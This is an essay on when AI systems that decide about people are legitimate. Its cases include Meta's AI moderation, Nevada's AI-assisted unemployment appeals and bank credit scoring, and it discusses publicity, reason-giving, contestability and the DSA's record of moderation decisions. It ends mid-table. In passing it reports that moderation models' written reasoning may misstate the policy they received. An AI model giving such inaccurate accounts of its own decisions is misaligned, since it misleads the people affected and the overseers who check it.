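# The legitimacy of AI systems that exercise authority over people: publicity, reasons and the right to contest

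## What it means for an AI system to exercise authority

Companies and public agencies use AI systems to make decisions about people, or to draft decisions that an official then signs. A person can lose an account, a benefit or a loan this way. Political philosophers have long asked what entitles a state to make such decisions and how it must make them. A smaller and newer literature applies the same questions to automated systems and the institutions that run them. Most of the decisions involve moderating what people may post, adjudicating claims and disputes, or gatekeeping (choosing who gets a loan, a job or a place).

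Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used AI for years to find spam and abusive posts, and has paid outside firms such as Accenture to supply human reviewers. In March, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company was testing tools built on large language models to sift posts and enforce its rules. Meta (2026) said it would deploy its newer systems over the next few years, once they consistently did better than its existing methods, and would rely less on outside vendors. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's AI had deleted accounts by mistake and that people who appealed often reached only more AI.

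Nevada's employment agency holds hearings over Zoom to decide appeals from people denied unemployment benefits. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), an AI system compares the hearing transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision, which a human appeals referee checks. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the launch of the Google-run tool was delayed because of disappointing accuracy. A hostile opinion piece in the same publication, *Wrong answers, faster*, puts the cost at $2.6 million and complains that claimants cannot opt out and might not know that software drafted their ruling. The private arbitration body AAA-ICDR also offers an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes, with a human arbitrator authorising each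 award.

The standard example of gatekeeping is a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay but cannot know in advance who they are. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes how a model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying from facts such as salary and existing credit, and the bank rejects anyone whose estimate falls below a cutoff. Employers can choose whom to interview in much the same way.

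All these cases contain a rule (Meta's terms of service, Nevada's unemployment law, the bank's cutoff), a finding about a particular person under that rule, and a consequence that applies to her whether or not she agrees. The deploying institution is the agency, company or tribunal on whose behalf the system decides, and the decision subject is the person it decides about. She may object to any of the three parts, since a finding can be false even when the rule is sensible, and a penalty can be disproportionate even when the finding is true.

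### Power, authority and legitimacy

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) distinguishes power *to* do things, which is close to ability, from power *over* someone, which is a relation between two parties. Only power over others raises the questions that follow. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) defines A as having power over B when A can shape B's prospects, options and attitudes and B cannot do the same to A. Meta has this kind of power over its users, for example, because it can close their accounts and they have no comparable control over Meta.

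Such power varies in degree (how much A can do to B), scope (how much of B's life it reaches) and concentration (how many people A has it over). Software tends to increase concentration. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that informs pre-trial detention decisions in the United States. Previously, a person could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through the proper legislative and judicial channels. The head of Northpointe, the firm behind COMPAS, could do so by telling the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

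Lazar proposes a rough test for whether a system itself holds power, or only the people who deploy it: something very likely has power over a person if it can substantially affect her, could have done otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. A system that only applies rules its owner wrote fails the test, and the owner holds the power, but a system that acts on what it has learned, at a speed and scale its owner cannot supervise, may pass. Lazar already considers it fairly clear that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have power over their users. For Meta, Nevada and the bank, the simpler description, that the deployer holds the power, still seems better because each can overrule its system or switch it off, though how firmly each is in control will vary.

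Authority is the *right* to exercise power. Legitimacy is a matter of how the holder uses it: someone exercises power legitimately when she keeps within the limits and procedures that bind her. The two come apart easily. A properly appointed appeals referee who rejects a claim without reading the evidence has authority and uses it illegitimately. A passer-by who reads every page and applies the law perfectly has no authority at all. (Lazar's phrase "automatic authorities" is a little misleading in this respect, since it covers any automated system that people use to exercise power, with or without the right to do so.)

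How strict these standards are depends on the stakes and on whether the power is used to govern. For Lazar, governing means deciding, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution runs. Nevada's agency plainly governs, and so does Meta when it polices speech. A bank that refuses a loan has power over the applicant, but whether it governs her is less clear.

### Rightful power and accepted power

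Whether power is rightful is a moral question, and the answer does not depend on what anybody believes. Much of the writing about AI and legitimacy addresses a sociological question instead, which is whether people *accept* power as rightful. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) follows the political theorist David Beetham and explicitly takes legitimacy to be a widespread belief, among the people subject to power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. A clearer name for this is perceived legitimacy.

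Abiri's main claim is that good performance does not produce such recognition. A system can pursue the right objectives and behave safely under testing, and people may still ask by what right anyone set those objectives for them. Abiri's evidence is social media, which gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet people came to question why a handful of firms should decide who gets heard. This shows that a system can be useful without people accepting its authority. It is weaker evidence that the cause was doubt about who put the firms in charge, because people also objected to what the platforms did to public life. In Abiri's account, recognition comes from rules made by institutions people already regard as speaking for them, reasons that ordinary people can follow, and credible review of disputed decisions.

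Perceived legitimacy has practical value, since people cooperate more readily with power they regard as proper, but it is an unreliable guide to whether that power is morally legitimate. Abiri cites survey research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legal formalities raised the perceived legitimacy of even online censorship, without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point out that Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came to light. They expect automated systems to mislead the public more than most institutions do, because people stop questioning what they use every day, computation seems objective, and the details are often a trade secret. They would still measure public acceptance, partly because campaigners can use its loss to force an institution to change.

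### Why a good system may have no right to decide

Public acceptance, then, does not settle who may decide, and Stone and Mittelstadt argue that accuracy and fairness don't either. They borrow Lazar's distinction between *who* exercises power, *how* they exercise it and *what* they use it for. (They call the "who" question one of legitimacy, whereas Lazar calls it one of authority.) Accuracy, fairness and efficiency all concern how power is exercised. They describe a decision process that works well, but don't explain why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, gets to set somebody's bail.

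Stone and Mittelstadt think much of the literature conflates these two questions. The legal scholars Calo and Citron, for instance, argue that agencies weaken their claim to delegated power when officials do not understand their own software and its errors accumulate. Stone and Mittelstadt worry that this argument suggests an agency would have a sound claim to that power if its tools were accurate and its officials understood them.

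Their example is a friend who is hopeless with money. You invest well, care about him and would manage his finances better than he does, but none of this entitles you to take them over. The example is persuasive but perhaps a bit too easy, because an adult's money is his own business, while no claimant has a right to rule on her own claim for benefits. Somebody else has to rule on it, so one could argue that it should be whoever does it best.

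Suppose a private company gets hold of Nevada's claims data, builds a model that makes fewer mistakes than the state's referees and treats every group alike, and begins using it to stop and start people's payments. A claimant might agree that the company judged her case correctly and still object that nobody gave it the job. Making the model more accurate would not address her objection.

Some philosophers, including Richard Arneson, reject this and defend an instrumental view, on which the right to rule comes from ruling well. They could say that the imaginary company causes confusion by competing with the state, and that our unease is about those bad effects. Lazar rejects the instrumental view, as do Stone and Mittelstadt, who hold that a moral complaint remains even when the results are good. They allow that good results can sometimes outweigh the complaint. For example, the apartheid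 government of South Africa was illegitimate, but it was still permissible, all things considered, for it to enforce the law against murder.

The argument is also narrower than it may seem. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that power the law has already conferred needs no new authorisation, so a bank that is entitled to refuse loans keeps that right when it buys a model. Their argument applies to new power, which typically appears when an institution brings in outside experts who end up making policy. Northpointe, for example, gained influence over detention that had belonged to the state. Whether a vendor such as Google gains comparable power in Nevada depends on how many of the choices that shape a ruling the vendor makes rather than the agency.

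Consent, public reason and democratic authorisation are three possible justifications for new power of this kind. Consent is hard to rely on because people often do not know that a system is judging them, and they often have no realistic alternative, especially if they are poor. Public reason, an idea associated with John Rawls, requires power to rest on grounds no reasonable person would reject. Stone and Mittelstadt think such grounds leave too much unsettled, since reasonable people disagree, for example, about how many defendants a court may wrongly detain to avoid releasing one who will reoffend. They put more hope in democratic authorisation, in which the people subject to the power have equal influence over who holds it. In the journal version, *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* (2025), they accept that consent and public reason can legitimate some systems, but they still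 prefer democracy.

### How the systems reach a decision

A scoring model, such as the bank's, represents a person as a list of measured facts, called features. Its developers fit it to records of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid, so that for any new list of features *x* it returns an estimated probability of repayment, *p̂*(*x*). The bank picks a cutoff *τ* and approves the loan if *p̂*(*x*) > *τ*. Suppose the cutoff is 0.9 and an applicant scores 0.87. The bank refuses her, although, if the estimate is sound, 87 in every 100 applicants like her would have repaid. No amount of data can determine where the cutoff should be. As Freiesleben and colleagues stress, people have to make that ethical choice about which mistakes to risk.

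Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of writing, and then train it further to follow instructions. An institution that wants a ruling gives the model the rule, the evidence and a request for a decision. The model writes its answer one token at a time, each depending on all the text before it. Nevada chose to add a retrieval step rather than train its own model, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. In this design, software first fetches relevant passages from a database of unemployment law and past appeals, and adds them to the model's input.

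A scoring model produces a number without reasons, and someone has chosen an explicit cutoff for it. A language model produces what looks like a reasoned judgment, and there may be no cutoff. The reasons it states may also not be the ones that produced the result.

Lazar gives three reasons why outsiders struggle to understand either kind of system. The first is secrecy. COMPAS is proprietary, and OpenAI would not disclose what data it used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, or how many parameters (learned internal values) the model had. The second is complexity. OpenAI did publish about 160 pages on GPT-4, but someone who read them all would still not know whether a given output came from the training data, one of several rounds of further training, or the filters around the finished product. The third is inscrutability. A learned model can encode billions of relations among variables,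 with jumps and reversals that match no human rule of thumb. Freiesleben and colleagues, for example, imagine a lending model whose output becomes more favourable when the applicant asks to borrow more.

Secrecy and inscrutability call for different remedies. A court or legislature could end secrecy by ordering disclosure, but publishing every parameter of a large model would do almost nothing to make it less inscrutable.

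*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a response to John Danaher's argument against rule by algorithm, holds that opacity undermines legitimacy only through the breaches of public rights and of duties to the public that it causes. On this view, one should ask what people can no longer do when they cannot see how an institution reached its decision.

### Publicity, reasons and challenge

People subject to an AI system's authority may be unable to tell whether anyone is abusing power over them. Under the publicity requirement, members of a community must be able to judge whether those with power over them have the right to it and use it legitimately. Lazar derives this requirement from the ideas of legitimacy and authority themselves. Reason-giving serves the individual. The institution owes the decision subject a statement of reasons explaining the particular decision it made about her. Contestability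 is her ability to challenge a past decision as wrong and to get it overturned if it is.

Contestability is easy to confuse with recourse, which is advice on what to change to get a different decision next time. Recourse assumes that the decision was correct, whereas contestability allows that it may be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that research on explaining AI decisions has mostly pursued recourse. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant to pay off an outstanding loan and reapply. If the bank rejected her because it had recorded her salary wrongly, that advice won't help her. She needs to see the recorded salary and reach someone who can reverse the decision.

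## Why people must be able to judge the power used over them

A claimant who loses her unemployment appeal in Nevada has an obvious personal interest in knowing why. Lazar argues that the other residents of the state have a claim to an explanation too, including those who will never be out of work, because the agency governs on their authority. In outline, the argument runs:

1. When the stakes are high, governing power is morally permissible only if it serves a justified aim, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to someone with proper authority. (An extremely valuable aim can sometimes make up for failures in the other two.)
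2. Procedures are legitimate and authority is proper only if the people who authorise the power can determine that this is so.
3. They can determine this only if those who hold the power can explain their decisions to them.
4. So an institution that uses AI to govern must be able to explain its decisions to the community.

### From rightful power to publicity

Premise 1 rests on three values that Lazar calls democratic. If A has power over B, B risks wrongful interference from A, which threatens her liberty. A also stands above B, which threatens their equality. A community in which A has power over everyone else does not fully govern itself. A good enough aim can outweigh these objections, but only if no less objectionable means would achieve it. Public authorisation and limits on A's power answer these objections better than a good aim does, because they give the community power over A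 in return.

Legitimate procedure limits power before, during and after a decision. Beforehand, the community settles what the power is for, confines it to a defined area and grants only as much as that purpose requires. During the decision, the institution follows clear rules that people could know in advance, treats like cases alike, and lets the person affected see the evidence and reasons against her and answer them. Afterwards, she or the public's representatives can challenge what the institution did, and can eventually replace the people in charge. Nevada's agency, for example, may decide whether a claimant qualifies for benefits but may not fine her for rudeness. It must apply the same test to her as to other claimants, and someone must be able to correct it if it doesn't.

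To support premise 2, Lazar imagines a state that pursues good aims but whose citizens cannot possibly find out whether it follows its procedures or has a right to rule. Lazar thinks it almost true by definition that such a state is neither legitimate nor properly authorised. The case is easiest to make for limits that apply after a decision, because people cannot hold officials to a standard unless they can tell whether the officials have met it. That seems right, but the example comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a state without working accountability already fails one of Lazar's tests, however well its officials behave.

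Lazar therefore needs a further argument to show that secrecy would also undermine the limits that apply before and during a decision, and appeals to equality. Social relations consist partly in how people understand them. Lazar says that someone who cannot tell whether others treat her as an equal is not their equal, although someone who mistakenly believes that they look down on her may still be. This claim is more debatable. If a claims officer treats every claimant impartially behind closed doors, the claimants lack any assurance of equal treatment, which is important, but it is odd to say that they lack equal treatment itself.

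To explain why authority needs public authorisation, Lazar compares authorisation with consent. Consent from someone who doesn't know what she is agreeing to counts for little. Consent generally has to be public as well. If you lend a friend your car while you are abroad and tell nobody, your neighbour has good reason to stop him driving off. You can also withdraw consent, so other people need a way to know that it still holds. Lazar then imagines a town that deputises 100 litter constables using a computer system that picks them at random, notifies only them and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. If she had authority, her order would give you a reason to obey and bystanders a reason not to interfere. But she cannot show that she has it, and Lazar concludes that the town tried and failed to grant her authority.

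Even if the constables have authority and merely can't prove it, that makes little difference to the person on the street. Governments have put real people in a similar position. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups and cancelling the visas of students whose posts showed it. The political theorist Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, cites a report of 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government initially pointed to a 1952 immigration statute and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. It did not show the students any evidence or explain what part the tool played. The department has authority over visas, but neither the students nor the American public could tell whether it was staying within the limits of that authority.

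Older methods of governing gave authorities a practical reason to be open. Legislatures have to publish laws for them to work, because people cannot follow a law they don't know about. Lazar's *Lecture I* (2024), on governing the "algorithmic city", points out that governing by software can be just as effective in secret. For example, a filter can block a post before it appears even if the user has never seen the rule. People can therefore judge such systems only if someone insists that they be open.

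### What the institution must explain, and to whom

An explanation, in Lazar's sense, gives its audience a justified understanding, and how much they need to understand depends on their purpose. In Premise 3 the purpose is to judge procedure and authority, so nobody has to trace a decision through a model's parameters. The institution should be able to show what rule it applied, what evidence it relied on, whether it treated like cases alike, and which people's choices led to the result. Human officials can show all this without anyone observing their thoughts directly. The institution should also be able to show that the result was not a fluke that a trivial change in the data, or the choice of another equally accurate model, would have reversed.

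Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how much people can learn from an explanation of this kind. An automated system sent thousands of notices demanding that people repay benefits. A class action later revealed that the system averaged people's incomes, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied. People could see the problem without understanding machine learning. Robodebt is an easy case, though, because averaging is simple arithmetic, and a rule that a model has learned from data would be harder to state.

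To establish authority, the institution needs an audit trail that leads from the decision to whoever made it, to whoever empowered them, and eventually to the public. Lazar's example is online copyright. Governments leave much of the enforcement to platforms, and typically shield them from liability if they promptly take down pirated material. The platforms remove more than the law requires because this is cheaper and safer for them. In effect they rewrite copyright law without authorisation, which an audit trail would reveal.

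The public also needs to know which value judgments went into the software that officials use on its behalf. Lazar compares a community that lacks this knowledge to a person who makes every decision by horoscope. Her life may happen to go well, but she directs it less than someone who understands her own choices.

Lazar holds that the institution owes all this primarily to the political community, and only secondarily to the decision subject. Suppose an official without authority stops the benefits of someone who was not entitled to them. She may have little to complain about, because the outcome was correct. Her fellow citizens still do, because they had a right to decide who would hold that power. (Others argue that the individual has her own right to reasons, which is compatible with Lazar's view.)

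The institution therefore need not explain every decision, provided that it could if asked. Explaining the system as a whole is often enough, particularly when single decisions matter little but their combined effect is large, as with the posts a platform chooses to promote. Still, Lazar wants the information to exist and to be within the community's reach. This is more than the hypothetical publicity that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) traces to Kant, which requires, roughly, that a policy could survive being made public.

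The explanation must also make sense to a reasonably competent citizen, and Pamuk doubts that current technical methods can achieve this. One common method is to build a simpler model that imitates the original and use it to estimate which inputs counted most. Most people can do little with the results, so they depend on experts who decide what to simplify and what to leave out. These experts often work for the firm that built the system. Pamuk would instead have officials justify the whole system in public by explaining what it aims to do, how well it does it, and who gains or loses from it. Citizens would judge their answers by standards that are open to political argument.

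This is a good proposal, but the public seems to need explanations as well as justifications. People could not tell from a justification of the system's aims and effects whether officials followed their procedures in running it, or had the right to run it at all. Lazar makes the same point against replacing explanations with justifications in general.

A common objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose a better treatment that doctors don't understand over a worse one that they do. Lazar replies that trials can measure how well a treatment works, and patients usually have reason to trust their doctors and share their aims, whereas government often lacks these advantages. When a judge detains a defendant because a model predicts his rearrest, for example, nobody will ever learn whether he would have been rearrested. *Explainability, Public Reason,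 and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that medical AI can be legitimate without being explainable, even for high-stakes decisions. Lazar could accept that conclusion about medicine, since a diagnosis does not usually govern anybody.

### Agencies, courts and the will of the legislature

Some political theorists draw a similar requirement for agencies and courts from Thomas Christiano's philosophy of democracy. For Christiano, a just society advances everyone's interests equally. But people disagree about what this involves, make mistakes, and are biased in how they interpret the interests of others, so institutions must treat people as equals in a way that people can see. Democratic lawmaking makes this equality visible. Agencies and courts have a more derivative authority, which depends on their carrying out the legislature's decisions and protecting that equality.

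On this argument, a public body may use machine learning only if its decisions serve the legislature's ends, rest on reasons that connect the law to the facts of each case, and come with reasons that the affected person and other interested parties can access. The argument concerns citizens as the people who must obey power, while Lazar focuses mainly on citizens as the people who authorise it.

Machine learning can undermine the practice of giving people reasons because it classifies them by their resemblance to others. The police may fine a driver they measured speeding, but not someone who merely owns a sports car, even if sports-car owners speed more often. A court that relies on a risk score comes uncomfortably close to treating the defendant like the sports-car owner, because the score is based on how similar people behaved and misses those who offended without being caught. The objection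 applies less clearly to a language model like Nevada's, which receives the claimant's testimony and the statute. Its draft can refer to both, but this doesn't prove that the recommendation was based on them.

Even when a system has reasons, people may be unable to find out what they are, partly because of secrecy and complexity. The theorists add that politicians and officials often know too little about the technology to supervise it, and that it can fail abruptly when an input changes in ways no human would notice.

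How serious the problem is depends partly on what the system replaces. An officer who compares a driver's face with the photograph on his licence does not explain how she recognised him, and nobody expects her to, so the driver loses no explanation when a roadside camera does the same job. The problem is more serious when software takes over a step for which officials used to give reasons. The way officials use the software also matters. Overworked staff may adopt the recommendations of a system that was only supposed to advise them, while staff at Sweden's public employment service seem to have intervened more than intended when using a profiling tool.

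Legitimacy also depends on the institutions around the system. An opaque system can still be democratically legitimate if the authorities give public reasons for introducing it and people can appeal to a body that is not itself automated. This may concede too much. A legislature could openly vote to settle benefit claims by lottery and publicly cite cost as the reason, but a claimant would have no reasons for her own result until she appealed.

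The appeal is therefore very important, and it is the stage where Nevada introduced AI. Because a human referee checks each draft, the arrangement arguably still meets the condition. But if referees came to approve drafts without much thought, the only stage meant to check automation would itself be automated in practice.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* questions whether standards like these apply to algorithms, because algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject, in the relevant sense, to the duties that a government breaches when it is opaque. This would be a problem if software ruled a society by itself, but in Nevada an agency is still in charge and has the duty to explain.

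### Can power be legitimate if people cannot tell?

Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, calls a value transparent if anyone of average mental capacities could feasibly come to know whether something has it. Brinkmann argues that legitimacy, understood as at least a permission to coerce, is not transparent. This challenges premise 2, which makes legitimacy depend on people being able to recognise it. Critics of the instrumental view of the right to rule have objected that nobody could tell when a ruler qualified. If Brinkmann is right, that is not a reason to reject the view.

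Brinkmann's direct argument is that extreme injustice makes power illegitimate, and that ordinary people sometimes cannot see such injustice. As an example, Brinkmann describes Smith, a talented working-class student of colour at a racist and classist college. His tutors judge him more harshly than his peers and help him less, other students denigrate him, and he eventually drops out. The dean sees only tough tutors and harmless banter. Everyone, perhaps including Smith, concludes that he lacked the talent. On a larger scale, many members of past societies built on slavery or colonial exploitation were in no position to know that their societies were unjust.

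This is compatible with premise 2. Lazar claims that power is legitimate only if people can tell that it is, and the example shows only that power can be illegitimate without their being able to tell. But the objection is easily repaired by adding a second college, where nobody mistreats anyone. The same dean would think that all was well at either college, so it is doubtful that he knows it even at the fair one. If ordinary citizens are like the dean, premise 2 seems to imply that fair institutions are illegitimate merely because the citizens would have missed any unfairness.

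Brinkmann argues indirectly against the premise. People use the idea of legitimacy to criticise the existing order, and that order shapes what they are able to notice. If legitimacy depended on what they could come to know from their position within it, some of the deepest criticisms would be ruled out. In Brinkmann's example, a radical feminist government that is dismantling patriarchy could have a right to make law and demand obedience, even over sexists who cannot see that it has this right.

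Lazar's best reply is probably to distinguish the aim of power from its procedure and authority. The sexist citizen cannot see that the government's aims are just, but premise 2 does not require him to. He can check records to find out whether the government won an election and followed the rules for making law.

The reply is weaker when the standard is that like cases must be treated alike, because Smith's tutors break it. Lazar could respond that the college should make the relevant facts available, such as marks and dropout rates by background. Brinkmann notes that some injustices can be discovered only through serious statistical work, but an institution can do that work and publish the results in a form ordinary people can follow.

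Brinkmann anticipates responses of this kind. One is to require only that *reasonable* people be able to tell. But the people around Smith are reasonable in the ordinary sense, and a stricter definition risks assuming what it should prove. Lazar's "reasonably competent" citizen raises the same question, although competence is easier to define without assuming the conclusion. Another response is to ask for as much transparency as possible, which would suit Lazar, who thinks that legitimacy comes in degrees. Brinkmann objects that this turns a strict requirement into one goal among several, and that such a change needs its own justification.

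Lazar can probably concede some of this. Institutions would still have to keep and provide the information that competent people need to check whether proper procedures were followed and whether those exercising power had the authority to do so. Those people would still miss some wrongs, and an institution that had done everything required of it might still be gravely unjust.

### How far the requirement binds private firms

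Lazar applies the publicity requirement to anyone, public or private, who governs when the stakes are high. Platforms enforce the law for states, and platforms make and enforce their own rules where states have none or don't enforce them. Meta's moderation therefore clearly falls under the requirement. Lazar doubts that users' agreement to the terms of service changes much, because they usually have no realistic alternative and because one user's data lets a company draw conclusions about people who never agreed to anything.

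In a 2022 draft, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar distinguished three ways of holding power. A public agency acts in the community's name. A company that does a job the state could have taken on acts on the community's behalf, and must meet much the same standards as the state. An ordinary business acts only with the community's permission. It must be able to show that it is authorised, but the procedural standards may not apply to it. The final version omits this classification and restricts the publicity requirement to high-stakes governing power. This makes the argument tidier but leaves it largely unclear how it applies to ordinary businesses.

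The older classification still helps with the bank, which lends with the community's permission. The bank should be able to show that the law entitles it to refuse loans, but it does not obviously owe the public an account of its cutoff, and whatever it owes the rejected applicant is based on her own interests. This could change if most lenders bought their scores from a single supplier, because that supplier's choices would affect who could borrow anywhere. Lazar notes that individually modest effects can add up to a great deal of power when that power is concentrated enough.

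The draft also contains an argument about competition that Lazar later dropped. If users of a capriciously run platform could move to a conscientious rival, their decision to stay might count as real consent, but only because the rival had gone to the expense of governing well. The capricious firm would be free-riding on its competitor, which is unfair and gives companies an incentive to let others bear the cost.

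### What may stay secret

If a search engine revealed exactly how it ranks pages, businesses would design their pages to exploit the system. Similarly, if Nevada's agency used a model to flag suspicious claims and announced that the model looks for several claims paid into one bank account, fraudsters would open more accounts.

Lazar accepts that the need for secrecy can sometimes override the publicity requirement, but thinks this need is mainly a reason against explaining decisions to the people they affect. If the explanation is for the community, the institution can give it to elected representatives in a secure setting. An army, for instance, should explain its use of AI to the representatives of the civilians it protects, but need not explain it to the enemy. Brinkmann describes a conscript sent to fight in a just war when only top politicians and diplomats know the reasons that make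 it just. On Lazar's view, it would matter whether elected representatives outside that group could examine those reasons.

This weakens the requirement, because most citizens would no longer judge the power themselves and would have to trust the people who judge it for them. It brings Lazar closer to the philosopher Fabienne Peter, whom Brinkmann discusses. Peter asks only that at least some citizens have access to what makes a decision legitimate. Pamuk's concern about experts also applies here, since representatives who cannot assess the model may rely on the firm that sold it.

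Voters may be able to manage with less information than most people assume. Kogelmann's *Secret Government* finds the usual arguments for openness in representative government surprisingly weak, according to an Independent Institute review. The review itself defends closed meetings on personnel matters, where people can speak freely about confidential information. That argument supports protecting discussion before a decision, but it gives an agency no reason to hide the rule it adopts.

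For the fraud check, it would make sense to separate the rules on who is entitled to benefits from the signals that prompt the agency to look more closely. Claimants need to know the rules to comply with them. The agency could disclose the signals only to a legislative committee or an independent auditor, who would also need to know how often the model flags honest claimants and whether it flags some groups more than others. Preventing fraud would not justify hiding that the check exists, who approved it or what happens to a claim after the model flags it. If the agency stops someone's payments, it can still withhold the signals that led it to investigate, but it has to show her the evidence that her claim was false so that she can answer it.

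## What institutions publish about their rules and decisions

An institution can publish its rules before it applies them and keep a public record of its decisions afterwards. Large social media platforms do both. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 26,000 words in Meta's content policy and about 3,000 in the policy of Bluesky, a smaller network. Since 2023, the European Union has required the largest platforms to file a public record of almost every moderation decision.

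### Policies that a model takes as input

Until recently, the written policy that users could read shaped automated moderation only indirectly. Staff labelled thousands of posts as allowed or forbidden, and developers trained a classifier to reproduce the labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, the classifier is never given the policy. It learns whatever distinguishes the forbidden examples from the allowed ones, and developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

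OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, take a developer's policy and a post, then write out some reasoning and a verdict. A gaming forum could give the model a rule against discussing cheats and reword the rule the next day without retraining anything. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that running a reasoning model on everything is expensive. It uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal version, Safety Reasoner, examines.

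When a model moderates posts by applying a written policy, the institution can improve publicity by publishing the exact text the model receives. If the model is also public, outsiders can test it with that policy on their own posts. However, a platform could publish one set of guidelines for users and give its model a longer, different one. Outsiders would also need to know about any classifier that screens posts first, since the model never applies the policy to posts that the classifier lets through.

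### One clause, two readings

Even the exact text of a rule leaves a lot open to interpretation. Bluesky applies the label "rude" to "rude or impolite content, including crude language and disrespectful comments, without constructive purpose". Suppose a city announces a new bus timetable and a resident replies, "Whoever came up with this crap should be ashamed." The policy's wording could support labeling the reply or leaving it alone. One model might label it rude because it is crude and insults somebody, while another might not, because an exasperated complaint about a public service arguably has a constructive purpose.

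Majumdar and colleagues found disagreements of this kind when they tested several models on 4,000 real Bluesky posts, giving each model the same policy divided into 177 rules. Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually agreed. Their agreement was lowest on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, at 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But when Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Two of the researchers then judged these cases, and agreed on which model had made the better decision only 40% of the time. It is therefore hard to say that either model misapplied the clause.

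Bluesky does not publish the rules that its human moderators follow when they apply the "rude" label. The researchers therefore wrote a substitute, using Bluesky's transparency report and the documentation of an image-recognition service that Bluesky uses. Adding this detail to the bare label descriptions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged, which suggests that the unpublished part of a policy can greatly affect how it is applied.

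Part of the rule a model applies may also come from its training. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts, so it may have learned their way of interpreting a policy as well as how to apply one. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), six models classified the same texts under the same policies. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. The best model did this on 52.2% of the texts, and the worst on 32.1%. OpenAI also warns that the reasoning its models write out may misstate the policy they received.

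The layout of the prompt can also affect decisions. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) found that restructuring a policy could change a model's verdicts on particular inputs, and so the outcomes for the people who posted them, even when the model's overall performance stayed about the same.

A published rule may even mislead people about what a system will flag. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post. One system, Meta's Llama Guard 3, has a public policy against content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. Read faithfully, that policy does not cover someone using a reclaimed word with pride, yet the system often flagged such posts as hateful. Chance and Chang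 conclude that whether a post using a reclaimed slur stays up depends less on a platform's stated policy than on whose system the platform bought. They tested older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and newer ones may well do better.

They also added an explicit exception to the policy of ShieldGemma, a Google model, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang take this to mean that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. The larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests that the exception had some of its intended effect, but a user who read it would expect the model to distinguish the two uses much more clearly.

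A platform can also change models without changing its written policy. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) studied what chatbots refuse to discuss, which is a different task from moderating posts. It found that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5, from the same company, 1.2%. Moderation also changed over time without any documentation.

For people to know what a rule means in practice, the institution should publish the full prompt, the model and its version, and a set of difficult cases with the verdicts it reached. Courts do something similar when they publish precedents. Examples can apparently convey much of what a detailed policy does, at least to a model. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the detailed policy with a set of past decisions, the best model they tested performed almost equally well.

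### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, has produced by far the largest public record of moderation decisions. Article 17 requires a platform to give the affected user a statement of reasons when it restricts content as illegal or contrary to its own terms. According to Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, the statement must cover:

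- what the platform did, such as removing the post or showing it to fewer people
- the facts it relied on
- the law or contractual term it applied
- whether it used automation to find the content or to decide
- how the user can seek redress

Article 24(5) requires online platforms to send these statements, without personal data and without undue delay, to a public database run by the European Commission. The Commission reports 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over a recent 180-day period, and the platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

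Papaevangelou and Votta note that a platform owes no statement of reasons when it removes content on the order of a court or public authority. The database therefore contains little information about censorship by governments, where the public's claim to an explanation is perhaps strongest.

Each statement becomes a row in the database. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the fields, which the following table summarises.

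| Subject | What the row contains | What has no field |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Type (text, image, video and so on) and date of posting; language is optional | The post itself, a link to it, its author |
| Action | The restriction, its start date and the countries it covers | Whether the user complained, and the result |
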